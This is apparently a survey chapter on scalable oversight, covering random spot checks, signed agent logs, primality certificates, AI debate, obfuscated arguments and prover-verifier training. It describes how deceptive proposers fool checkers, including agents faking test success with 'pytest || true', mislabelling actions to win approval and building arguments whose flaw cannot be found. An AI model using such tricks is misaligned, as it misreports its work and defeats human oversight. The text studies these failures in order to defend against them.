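This check takes less computation than multiplying A by B, because the checker only multiplies a matrix by a single column. For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the proposer gives 51 as the last entry.

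| t | A times (B times t) | C times t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fail |

Two of the four possible columns expose the error, and at least half do for matrices of any size. If an entry of C is wrong, one position in t multiplies it. Changing that position from 0 to 1 while the rest of t stays fixed changes the difference between the two answers, so the answers can agree for at most one of the two values. This makes q one half. With error-free checking, four passes give an evidence value of 16 and five give 32, so five are enough.

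Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with multiplying 20-by-20 matrices outright. Outright multiplication is an exact test, but in their model the human checker does it correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the checker may accept a false claim 6.2% of the time. The five smaller checks reduce that to 3.3% and still guarantee that the checker accepts a true claim 91.1% of the time. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If outright multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets both of their targets, because the checker may then accept a false claim only 3.4% of the time and accepts a true one 96.6% of the time.

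The checker could also apply this test to a finished answer without asking the proposer anything, so the example shows the value of small random checks more than the value of dialogue. Few claims have a structure that makes checking this easy, and for some arguments nobody knows of a small check with a useful chance of exposing an error.

### Following suspicions without losing the guarantee

A checker who asks only random questions ignores useful clues. If the proposer hesitates about Friday's room bookings, for example, it makes sense for the organiser to check Friday. But a deceptive proposer could hesitate about Friday on purpose because the conflict is on Tuesday. An organiser who follows every such clue might never check Tuesday, and the bound on false passes would no longer hold.

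Zhang and colleagues solve this by having the checker ask a random question with a fixed probability r in each round and otherwise follow its suspicions. Let s be the lowest chance that a random question exposes a false claim when the checker makes no mistake. Then q = 1 − r × s. The proposer sees the question but not how the checker chose it, so it cannot be careful only when the question is random.

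The calculation assumes that the follow-up questions catch nothing. They may catch a lot, and any failure still leads to rejection, but the checker cannot rely on them because the proposer may have steered its choice of questions. For the list of 20 requirements, replacing half the random questions with follow-ups raises the number of passes required from 59 to 119.

With 100 requirements, random questions in a fifth of the rounds, and c at 0.9, the number of passes needed rises to 1,663. A checker limited to 20 rounds could never accept a schedule on these terms, so its rates of accepting false and true claims would both be zero. Most of the difficulty comes from the length of the list, since the checker would need 332 passes even if all its questions were random.

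### Reports and records

So far, the checker has run every check itself, but often it only receives a report that someone else ran the check. The proposer's own report that the tests passed adds no evidence, because a dishonest proposer could send the same report about a failing patch, so q is 1. A record of the tests is stronger evidence if the proposer could not have written it.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) uses this distinction to design proof-carrying messages, a format for communication between AI agents. An agent's requests to use tools go through a separate service called the signer, which keeps a log that the agent cannot alter. For important steps, such as running tests, another trusted program does the work and reports the result to the signer. When the agent later tells a second agent that the tests passed, it attaches the relevant log entries. The second agent checks their signatures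 and classifies the claim as proven, unproven or failed. It never classifies a claim as proven if the only support is the sender's own report.

Much of the design deals with genuine records that don't prove what the sender claims. For example, an agent could run its tests with the command "pytest || true", which reports success even if the tests fail. The format therefore accepts only a single plain command from a fixed list of test programs. An agent can also name its own actions, so it could call a request to read a file "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and cite that approval as permission for a refund. To prevent this, the receiver must see what the person was asked to approve.

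In Ghosh's benchmark of 926 messages, 712 contained lies. A receiver using the new format rejected 626 of the lies, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10. A receiver that checked only the signature on each message accepted 643. All ten lies accepted under the new format relied on true but outdated records. In five cases, the tests had passed, but then the code changed and they failed. In the other five, the sender cited an earlier version of a file that had since changed.

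The resulting error rate of 1.4% depends on which lies Ghosh chose, so it is not an upper bound on false passes. A proposer that knew the weakness could use outdated records every time. Receivers can guard against this by rejecting any record older than the latest change to the code. They still have to trust the signer and check which tests ran, because a test command can succeed without running any tests, and the agent may have written the settings that decide which tests run.

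The format also sometimes rejects honest messages. In two cases, the sender had claimed only to have reached a website, which was true, but the site had answered with a "not found" error and the log had recorded the attempt as a failure.

An agent can misuse even good records if it decides what follows from them. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) takes that decision away from the agent. Suppose a company will investigate a reported software flaw if the report includes a description and either a severity rating with a reviewed advisory or a link to a published advisory. PRIME fixes these combinations before any checking starts. A separate program then records the result of each check and blocks any conclusion that isn't supported by a complete combination.

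The main experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, a language model from 2024. When the agent could see the requirements but nothing enforced them, it reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7% of 480 tasks. With PRIME it reported none, as the design guarantees. With blocking alone, though, the agent often settled for a weaker conclusion than it could have justified, so its average score for justified conclusions was 30.1 out of 100. The score rose to 45.5 when PRIME suggested which checks to try next, and to 59.2, the highest possible on these tasks, when the program ran the remaining checks itself.

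PRIME is more lenient about a failed check than Zhang and colleagues' protocol. If the advisory has not been reviewed, the agent can still try the link, and if that also fails, it may reach a weaker conclusion. Khosravi and Huo warn that "Authorization is not truth", because the requirements or the recorded results may be wrong.

### Certificates

How far a record can be trusted depends on who keeps it, whereas a formal certificate contains everything needed to check the claim. *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, by Bowers and Ludäscher, describes a conversation in which a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model runs a short program that tries possible divisors, and answers yes. A sceptical user would have to trust the program or repeat the work.

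The model then produces a Pratt certificate, which certifies that a number N is prime. The certificate lists the prime factors of N − 1 and gives a number w such that dividing w^(N − 1) by N leaves a remainder of 1, while dividing w^((N − 1)/p) by N leaves a different remainder for each listed prime p.

For N = 7, the prime factors of N − 1 = 6 are 2 and 3, and w can be 3. When divided by 7, 3⁶ = 729 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3³ = 27 leaves 6 and 3² = 9 leaves 2. Only a prime passes this test, because the powers of w must leave N − 1 different remainders that share no factor with N. Those remainders must be all the numbers from 1 to N − 1, so none of these numbers shares a factor with N.

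For the user's number, N − 1 is 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, so the checker needs to calculate only five remainders and confirm that the four listed factors are prime. If the arithmetic is correct, no false claim can pass, so q is 0. Even if the checker were right only 95% of the time, a single pass would have an evidence value of 20.

The user then asks why the certificate proves anything. The model explains the number theory in prose, so the user is again relying on the model's word. In the last step, the model writes the theory and the certificate for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The user now has to trust Lean and check that the formal statement matches the original question.

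### Deliberation without a false-pass bound

Most questions have neither a certificate nor a complete list of requirements. Developers can train a proposer to give answers that are easier to check, but that alone does not provide a value for q. The exchanges over sub-claims described earlier, which Sedoc and colleagues published in May 2026 as Prover–Verifier Deliberation, have the protocol's form but not its guarantee. An answer fails if the checker has not accepted it after twelve turns. The method has no evidence value and no random questions, and its standard instructions allow the checker to accept an answer without challenging anything.

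Sedoc and colleagues report an answer if the checker accepts it and the proposer has never changed it. They set the others aside for a stronger model or a person. Coverage is the share of answers they report, and precision is the share of reported answers that are correct. The table gives results for five pairings on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, the two question sets described earlier.

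| Proposer | Checker | Questions | Coverage | Precision | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
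| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The first row is the main result. Out of 100 questions, the system would report 77 answers, of which about 65 would be right. An appendix lists a second set of results for the same pair, with 93.5% precision at 54.5% coverage, and Zhang and colleagues use these figures. The two sets differ too much for either to count as a precise measurement.

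A checker can also have high precision mainly because the proposer is usually right. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered nearly every question correctly, so the answers its checker accepted were only slightly more accurate than the rest. When GPT-5.5-pro replaced that checker and the proposer could make up to six attempts, precision stayed at 97.3%, coverage rose to 75%, and accuracy among the answers it did not accept fell to 80%. The stricter checker was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it needed about 29 model calls per question instead of four.

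In a simpler method, Sedoc and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer each question eight times and reported only the answers on which all eight attempts agreed. This gave 91.5% precision at 72% coverage, which is more accurate than the deliberation in the first row, but it took eight calls per question instead of about three. The two methods made different mistakes. On the 54% of questions where both were confident, 96.3% of the answers were right, so using both may be better than choosing one.

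On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest, a difference that could just barely be due to chance. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger pair, did much better on the same questions, but their accepted answers were also less accurate than the rest on the 25 engineering questions.

The suggestion that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted what it could not evaluate makes sense, because a checker needs different abilities to catch different errors. It can notice a wrong sign or an invalid step even if it doesn't know the answer, but it usually has to know something about the subject to notice that a confidently stated fact is false. The checker's standard instructions were to accept reasoning that was logically sound and consistent, and an argument built on an obscure false fact can be both.

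This kind of ignorance leads to false acceptances because the system in effect follows the lenient default, "accepted unless refuted". Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, a sub-claim the checker could not test would have counted as having no evidence, and the answer would have failed when the rounds ran out. The same ignorance would then have reduced completeness instead of soundness.

Sedoc and colleagues suggest that users can tell from a collapse in the signal that questions are beyond a checker's ability, even without an answer key. But measuring the signal means comparing the accuracy of accepted answers with that of the rest, which requires knowing which answers are right, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A user with new questions would first have to test the pair on similar questions with known answers.

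## False arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A checker may accept a false argument it cannot evaluate, even when a well-informed opponent is there to challenge it. A proposer can build the argument so that even an opponent who knows the conclusion is wrong cannot find the step that fails. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The problem has troubled designers of debate protocols since 2020, and the solutions found so far cover only some kinds of claim.

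### Recursive debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In the recursive form of debate:

1. The proposer splits its claim into parts that together imply it.
2. The opponent picks a part to dispute.
3. The proposer splits that part in the same way, and the opponent picks again.
4. When a part is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and that decides the whole debate.

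In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a debater who claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debater says that five of them are no larger than 10, and the opponent disputes this. The debater then says that two of those five lie between 5 and 10, and the opponent disputes that too. The judge now has to check only the numbers between 5 and 10, of which only 7 is prime.

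If every claim splits into two parts, 20 rounds of debate can reach any one of more than a million smallest parts, and the judge checks only that one. This is why ideal debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE. But an ideal debater has unlimited computing power, so it always knows which part to dispute.

### The hidden factor

Suppose a proposer claims that 91 is prime. If it were, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal its factors. Here it is easy to find that 7 is one. A computer can still run this kind of test quickly on a number of several hundred digits made by multiplying two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors.

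Suppose the proposer claims that a number N, which is the product of two different primes, is itself prime. It argues that N has no factor between 2 and the square root of N, divides that range into intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims about the intervals is false, because the smaller prime lies in one of them. The opponent knows this from running a primality test, but it would have to factor N to say which claim is false.

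If the opponent guesses, the proposer cuts the chosen interval into smaller ones and the opponent has to guess again. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) uses the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Halving the range down to a single candidate would take about 1,024 rounds, and an opponent that guessed every time would have one chance in 2¹⁰²⁴ of reaching the factor. Questioning the proposer doesn't help either, because the proposer can't locate the factor.

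The judge needs a rule for an opponent who says that there is an error somewhere but cannot point to it.

| Rule | False claim with one hidden flaw | True claim with an equally long argument |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent must point to the error or lose | accepted | accepted |
| The proposer must prove every step or lose | rejected | rejected if there are too many steps to check |

Barnes and Christiano show a problem with the second rule. An honest debater might cite a reliable test as evidence that RSA-2048 has factors, and give a long proof that the test works. A dishonest opponent can reply that some step of the proof must be wrong, though it cannot say which. The honest debater makes the same reply about the intervals. In both cases the judge sees a long argument in which every step that anyone checks is right.

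Random checks are of little use against such arguments. If one step in a million is false, a checker following Zhang and colleagues' rule with a tolerated error of 0.05 would need about three million passes, which is more work than reading the whole argument.

The danger lies in subjects that lack the shortcuts a judge could use for factoring. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn that errors in a proof about primality tests are much easier to find than factors, so an opponent's failure to find an error would be stronger evidence that the proof is correct. A judge could also demand a Pratt certificate, which the proposer could not produce for a composite number.

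### What cross-examination fixed

Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem while testing debate at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. People stood in for the AI systems and argued about physics puzzles that the judges found confusing. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

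In free-form debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of the argument. Recursion made dodging harder, but the dishonest debater could still exploit ambiguous terms. For example, a debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the water spills over. If the opponent disputed that the iceberg displaces more water, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does sink lower. If the opponent disputed that the water spills over, the debater could say that it meant the ice and the air together.

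The researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the moment it made a statement. The copy therefore doesn't know which step the opponent later attacked. If it always gives the statement the same meaning, one of the argument's steps is false and the opponent can dispute it. If its answers vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions take exponentially long to check.

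Cross-examination works like a commitment store that also covers statements the debater has not yet made. It prevents a proposer from changing its answers, but it doesn't expose an error in consistent answers if the proposer cannot locate that error. In the factoring example, a saved copy of the proposer would have no more information about the factor than the original.

By 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. Their method is to find a sub-claim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong, then argue that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer.

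The problem can also be shown in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the proposer picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true, so nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. The proposer can then defend each assertion in the same way, using a new statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, each with less than a 0.1% chance of being the false one.

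Honest arguments about the physics puzzles looked much the same. Two of them reached around 30 statements each with less than half the argument written out, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single statement to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano report examples rather than success rates, so their work shows that people can build false arguments of this kind but not how often judges would believe them.

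An expert may know that an answer is right but be unable to prove it to a layperson, because the knowledge rests on experience and intuition. The expert then has to defend the answer with an argument that doesn't follow their own thinking, and may be no better than anyone else at finding errors in that argument.

One possible solution is for the debaters to write out the entire argument in a form that people can check, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this version may be far too long to write, even if the AI system's own reasoning was short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Most later work pursues robustness.

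### Estimating instead of pointing

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) describes a protocol in which the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. It no longer has to name the error. The proposer then has to show that an estimate is wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, published a corrected version in July 2026, because the main theorem of the earlier preprint contained an error. The corrected protocol works as follows:

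1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. If it matches the proposer's answer, the proposer gets a small starting reward.
2. The proposer says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely each combination of true and false parts is.
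4. A random draw from these probabilities marks each part true or false, which in turn makes the claim true (1) or false (0). If the proposer said "too low", its reward is this value minus the earlier estimate. If it said "too high", the sign is reversed, and if it said "about right", it gets nothing.
5. The proposer picks a part, and steps 2 to 4 start again with the estimate for that part.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

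The estimator loses whatever the proposer gains. The possible reward also grows each round and is largest at the end, when a person decides.

In a small version of the factoring example, there are eight intervals, the judge has time to search one, and neither side knows which contains the factor. The proposer claims that N is prime. The estimator has run the test, so it gives this claim a probability of 0, and the proposer gets no starting reward. The estimator then says that exactly one interval contains a factor and that each of the eight is equally likely to be the one. Each statement that an interval is empty therefore has a probability of 7/8, but the probability that all eight are true is 0. This matches the first estimate, so the proposer gains nothing from step 4.

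The proposer must now pick an interval. If it says that 7/8 is too low, it gains 1/8 when the interval is empty, which happens seven times in eight, and loses 7/8 when the judge finds the factor, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" reverses the gains and losses, and the average is still zero. The proposer would have done better to admit that N is composite and collect the starting reward.

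The general proof requires only that the proposer cannot, on average, tell answers drawn from the estimates apart from the true answers. The estimates can then be wrong, because the proposer cannot predict the direction of any error well enough to exploit it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every proposer, some estimator achieves this with comparable computing effort.

The estimator's effort is guaranteed to be comparable only when each split has few parts, because the bound contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts, about 17 million for eight, and about 10⁹⁰ for a hundred. The proof also builds the estimator from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so it shows only that a good estimator exists. Developers would have to find one by training.

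The estimator must also have access to whatever the proposer knows. A proposer that made N by multiplying two secret primes would know which interval to pick, and could gain 7/8 by saying that 7/8 was too high. When a reader of the 2025 post asked about flaws that only the proposer can see, Irving replied that the two sides should be the same or similar models, and that the guarantee fails if the proposer is much stronger.

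### Stability

An estimator can also be dishonest. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 true parts, and the estimator says that exactly one is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. This implies that the claim is certainly false, yet the estimator gives each part a 99% probability of being true, which is only one percentage point too low. The honest proposer can dispute any part, but exposing so small an error gains it only 0.01 in the last round.

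The estimator could not do this if the claim had broader support. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published papers support a certain method, and 66 of them do. To deny the claim, the estimator has to estimate that at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support the method. However it spreads this error across the 66 papers, its estimate for at least one must be off by at least 17/66, or about 26 percentage points. The proposer can pick that paper and collect a substantial reward.

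Stability measures this difference. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the claim has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. A lower ρ is better. The argument with 100 necessary parts has a ρ of 100, while the one about the papers has a ρ of about 4.

If an honest proposer can answer every part correctly and has a ρ-stable argument with d levels of splitting, its average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. A proposer that answers only half the questions correctly can be limited to about half that. With ρ at 4 and three levels, these rewards are 1/256 and 1/512, so it would take many debates to tell the two proposers apart. For a chain of 20 splits, each into two necessary parts, the honest proposer's reward is less than 1/2,000,000.

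If no stable argument is available, an honest proposer may receive as little reward as a dishonest one, and the protocol cannot distinguish the two. The user should treat this outcome as no answer. Accepting the claim would let obfuscated arguments through, and treating it as refuted would be just as wrong, since "no" would need a stable argument of its own. This is the default "rejected unless shown", applied to arguments too delicate to check. Soundness doesn't require stability, so using the protocol on an unsuitable question sacrifices only completeness.

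That limitation may be serious. In the discussion of the 2025 post, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated is enough to keep false claims out, but for Barnes the difficulty had always been how to accept the long, true arguments that look the same. The protocol doesn't do this for the original physics examples.

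Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply, in effect, that people should distrust an argument that rests on many uncertain judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. They suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for mathematical steps, where long chains are harmless, and debate for the rest. A programmer could also make the argument for a patch more stable by using overlapping tests, so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. But the tests have to provide independent evidence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a human judge can recognise when they do.

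### A cheaper opponent

The guarantee of prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy depends on the proposer it faces. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removed both limits in October 2026. Their protocol covers the same class of problems and is simpler:

1. The proposer splits its claim into parts and states whether each part is true or false.
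2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit fixed in advance, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and the debate continues with that part.
4. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining part. The proposer wins if its answer was right.

The smallest ρ for which an argument is stable measures its sensitivity. In the example of the 99 papers, the opponent picks one of the 66 that supposedly support the method. If the majority claim is false, at least 17 of them must fail, so the opponent has about a one in four chance of picking a bad one. If the proposer had named only 50 supporting papers, a single bad one would overturn the majority. The opponent would then object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer would lose without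 anyone reading a paper.

With ρ at 4 and three levels of splitting, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 191 times raises this to at least 95%. If every split has 99 parts, the full argument has 970,299 smallest parts, far more than the number of debates.

This guarantee applies to each claim, however the proposer behaves. Honest play is a dominant strategy here for both sides, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds the best reply. Li and colleagues expect dominant strategies to be easier to train, although that is a separate question from whether they exist.

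An ordinary program could now play the opponent, because the role requires only the structure of the argument and a source of random numbers. The opponent no longer needs to know which part is false, or even how likely each part is to be false.

The theorem assumes that the human judgements are always right, which matters when there are many of them. If the judge wrongly ruled against one true part in a hundred, an honest proposer would win all 191 runs only about 15% of the time. Allowing the proposer an occasional loss would not help much, because a proposer with a false claim might lose only one run in 64.

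Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can collect judgements but cannot use any knowledge of how people reach them. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ judgements, which is 58 in the example.

In the warehouse patch example, the proposer might argue that none of 400 functions depends on the old behaviour. A single exception would make this claim false, so ρ is 400. The opponent must either reject the argument as too sensitive or pick a function at random, with a 1 in 400 chance of finding the exception.

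### Doing without a rival

Debate also needs two systems that won't cooperate against the judge. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which tells the truth, and that developers may have no model they can trust to do so. In July 2026 they presented single-proposer protocols, which they call doubly-efficient interactive proofs. An honest proposer needs only a feasible amount of computing, and the checker needs far less.

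Classical interactive proofs also need only one proposer, but they apply to computations that somebody has written down exactly. Nobody can write down human judgement this way, so Chen and colleagues treat it as an oracle, a function that the parties can consult but not inspect. Chen and colleagues also restrict the problem, because an earlier result shows that no efficient protocol of this kind can cover every computation that uses an oracle.

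Their main restriction is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. One of their protocols has three steps:

1. The proposer lists every judgement that the computation uses, with its answer, and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It can no longer change the list without being caught.
2. The proposer proves that the computation gives the claimed result if the listed answers are right.
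3. The checker picks entries at random, the proposer reveals them, and a person checks the answers.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong. When ε is 1%, checking 299 random answers finds a wrong one with 95% probability, however long the list is. Chen and colleagues argue that any result based on human judgement ought to be robust, since people make mistakes. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. The factoring argument is not robust, because one wrong answer about any interval reverses the result.

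The fingerprint is secure only against a proposer with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against any proposer, but the checker must do more work. Another protocol drops the robustness requirement and instead requires the oracle's answers to follow a low-degree polynomial, a simple algebraic pattern. The checker then needs to consult the oracle only once. A database can be extended to follow such a pattern, but there is no reason to think human judgement does.

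In October 2026, Guan, Kalai and colleagues replaced the cryptography with rewinding, which a checker can do to an AI model but not to a person (*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*). The checker saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. The model's answer to one question cannot depend on the other questions, so it has to behave as if it had fixed all its answers beforehand. Barnes and colleagues used saved copies in cross-examination for much the same reason.

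With rewinding, the protocol is sound even against a proposer with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements is still proportional to 1/ε. The checker must control the machine the model runs on. If the model can store information somewhere that the checker doesn't reset, the guarantee fails. The checker also has to read a full description of the computation once in advance, though it can reuse this work for later inputs.

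Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. In place of a person, they used a small program that guesses a digit from six visible pixels. Each computation ran this program on many random sets of pixels and took a majority vote. The largest computation used about 67 million guesses. The checker typically examined 76 of them and had less than one chance in a trillion of accepting a false result. So few checks are enough only if about three in ten guesses would have to be wrong to change the vote, which means this computation was very robust. At the largest sizes, the checker took about an eighth as long as a direct calculation, but the proposer took about 60 times as long.

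The table compares the five approaches. For the debates, d is the number of levels in the argument.

| Protocol | Main assumptions | Human judgements | Claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive debate (Irving and colleagues) | the opponent can find the false part | one per debate | all of PSPACE, in theory |
| Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | the estimator can use the proposer's abilities | one per debate, with roughly ρᵈ debates for a useful training signal | those with stable arguments, on average |
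| Sensitive debate (Li and colleagues) | the opponent follows the sampling rule | roughly ρᵈ, more for greater certainty | those with stable arguments, in every case |
| Single proposer (Chen and colleagues) | for the version described above, limited computing power | roughly 1/ε | robust computations |
| Rewinding (Guan and colleagues) | the checker can fully reset the proposer | roughly 1/ε | robust computations |

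Stability and robustness are closely related because both require a false result to involve many errors or errors that are easy to find. The practical difference is that a debater can decide how to split a claim during the debate, whereas the single-proposer protocols need the whole computation laid out in advance. The single-proposer protocols therefore suit a fixed procedure, such as asking the same questions about every passage of a contract, better than an open-ended investigation.

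All five also treat the human judgements as the standard of truth. Robustness protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a bias that affects more than a fraction ε of the answers. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people consistently rated pleasant claims as more probable than unpleasant ones. Irving agreed that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if the debate worked perfectly. He gave AI safety research as a likely case, because people tend to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

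## Legibility and training for checkable answers

Debates and single-proposer protocols both end with a judge evaluating a few small statements, which helps only if the judge can tell whether they are right. Developers can make this more likely by training the proposer to write answers that are easy to check. Since 2021, several groups have tried this by training a proposer against a weaker checker.

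### What legibility means

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) splits legibility into two conditions to test whether a weaker checker can reliably judge an argument. Completeness requires the helpful proposer's solutions to be right and the checker to accept them. Soundness requires the checker to reject every wrong solution that any proposer of the same kind could write. No person or language model meets these conditions perfectly, so researchers measure how often a checker accepts right solutions and how often it accepts wrong ones written to fool it.

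A test of legibility therefore needs wrong arguments as well as right ones, and its result depends on who checks and for how long.

An argument can be easy to read without being legible, meaning easy to check. The claim "The patch is safe because nothing else depends on the old behaviour" is easy to read but very hard to check. A Pratt certificate, which proves that a number is prime, is a list of numbers that most readers can't interpret, but a short program can check it.

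Legibility also differs from correctness, since a false statement such as 7 × 12 = 91 can be easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues' definition includes correctness, requiring the proposer to be right every time. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, drop that requirement because a model may get some problems wrong and still give checkable proofs for the others.

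A legible argument does not have to show how the proposer found the answer. Suppose a model guesses that 7 divides 91 because it has often seen the two numbers together, and then offers 7 × 13 = 91 as its argument. Anybody can check the multiplication, although it played no part in the guess. A full record of the calculations inside the model would be faithful to the process, but nobody could check the answer from it. The difference between the argument and the process doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether 7 divides 91, but it does matter to one who reads an argument to find out why a model chose a particular code patch.

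### The prover-verifier game

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the training method. It rewards the checker for giving the right verdict and the proposer for getting the claim accepted, whether or not it is true. In one experiment, the claim was that a small plus sign hidden in a grid of red and blue cells was blue. The checker could look at only part of the grid, so it needed the proposer to tell it where to look. After training, the proposer sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the checker rejected the claim.

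High accuracy during training can mislead because the checker may have learned to spot a "tell", a habit in the proposer's messages that happens to accompany false claims. To test for this, Anil and colleagues froze the checker, then kept training the proposer and directly optimised individual messages against it. The checker still accepted the true claims and rejected all or nearly all of the false ones. Another checker, trained with a proposer that argued only for true claims, accepted every false claim in the same test.

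### Why it matters who commits first

Training of this kind aims at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing only its own. Whether the checker at equilibrium is sound and complete depends on which side commits first, fixing its strategy while the other can still respond.

In Anil and colleagues' game, a proposer that commits to its strategy first does best by telling the checker nothing useful, which they call "flood-the-zone". The proposer's loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the checker gives the claim of being true. Suppose half of all claims are true, and the proposer sends a short message for 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones, and a long message otherwise. The checker adapts by setting p to 0.99 for short messages and 0.01 for long ones. The proposer then loses 0.01 half the time and 4.61 the other half, or 2.31 on average. If all its messages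 look alike, p is always 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

If the checker commits first, it can commit to accepting only claims with a valid proof. The proposer's best reply is to send a valid proof whenever one exists. If both sides commit at the same time, this good outcome is still an equilibrium, but so is a useless one in which the proposer sends noise and the checker ignores it, because neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

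Paradise (2026), in *Self-Proving Models*, a lecture at MIT, summarises these results for proofs that consist of a single message.

| Who commits first | Is every equilibrium sound and complete? | Is every sound and complete pair an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | no | no |
| Checker | yes | yes |
| Both at once | no | yes |

The checker must also commit to a way of checking before it sees the particular claim. Otherwise it could choose the right verdict for that claim without ever learning to check anything.

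These results assume that the proposer finds its best reply. In real training it may not, and a checker can then look sound only because the proposer's attacks were too weak.

### Helpful and sneaky proposers

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the game to language models in 2024. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and models from the GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the checker had about a thousandth of the proposer's computing power, measured by the effort that went into its initial training. Each round had three steps:

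1. The researchers trained a fresh checker to score right solutions above wrong ones, using solutions from the starting model and from earlier rounds.
2. They froze the checker and trained the proposer, which a prompt told to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful proposer earned most for right solutions that the checker scored highly, and the sneaky one for wrong solutions that it scored highly.
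3. They added the new solutions to the checker's training material and started again.

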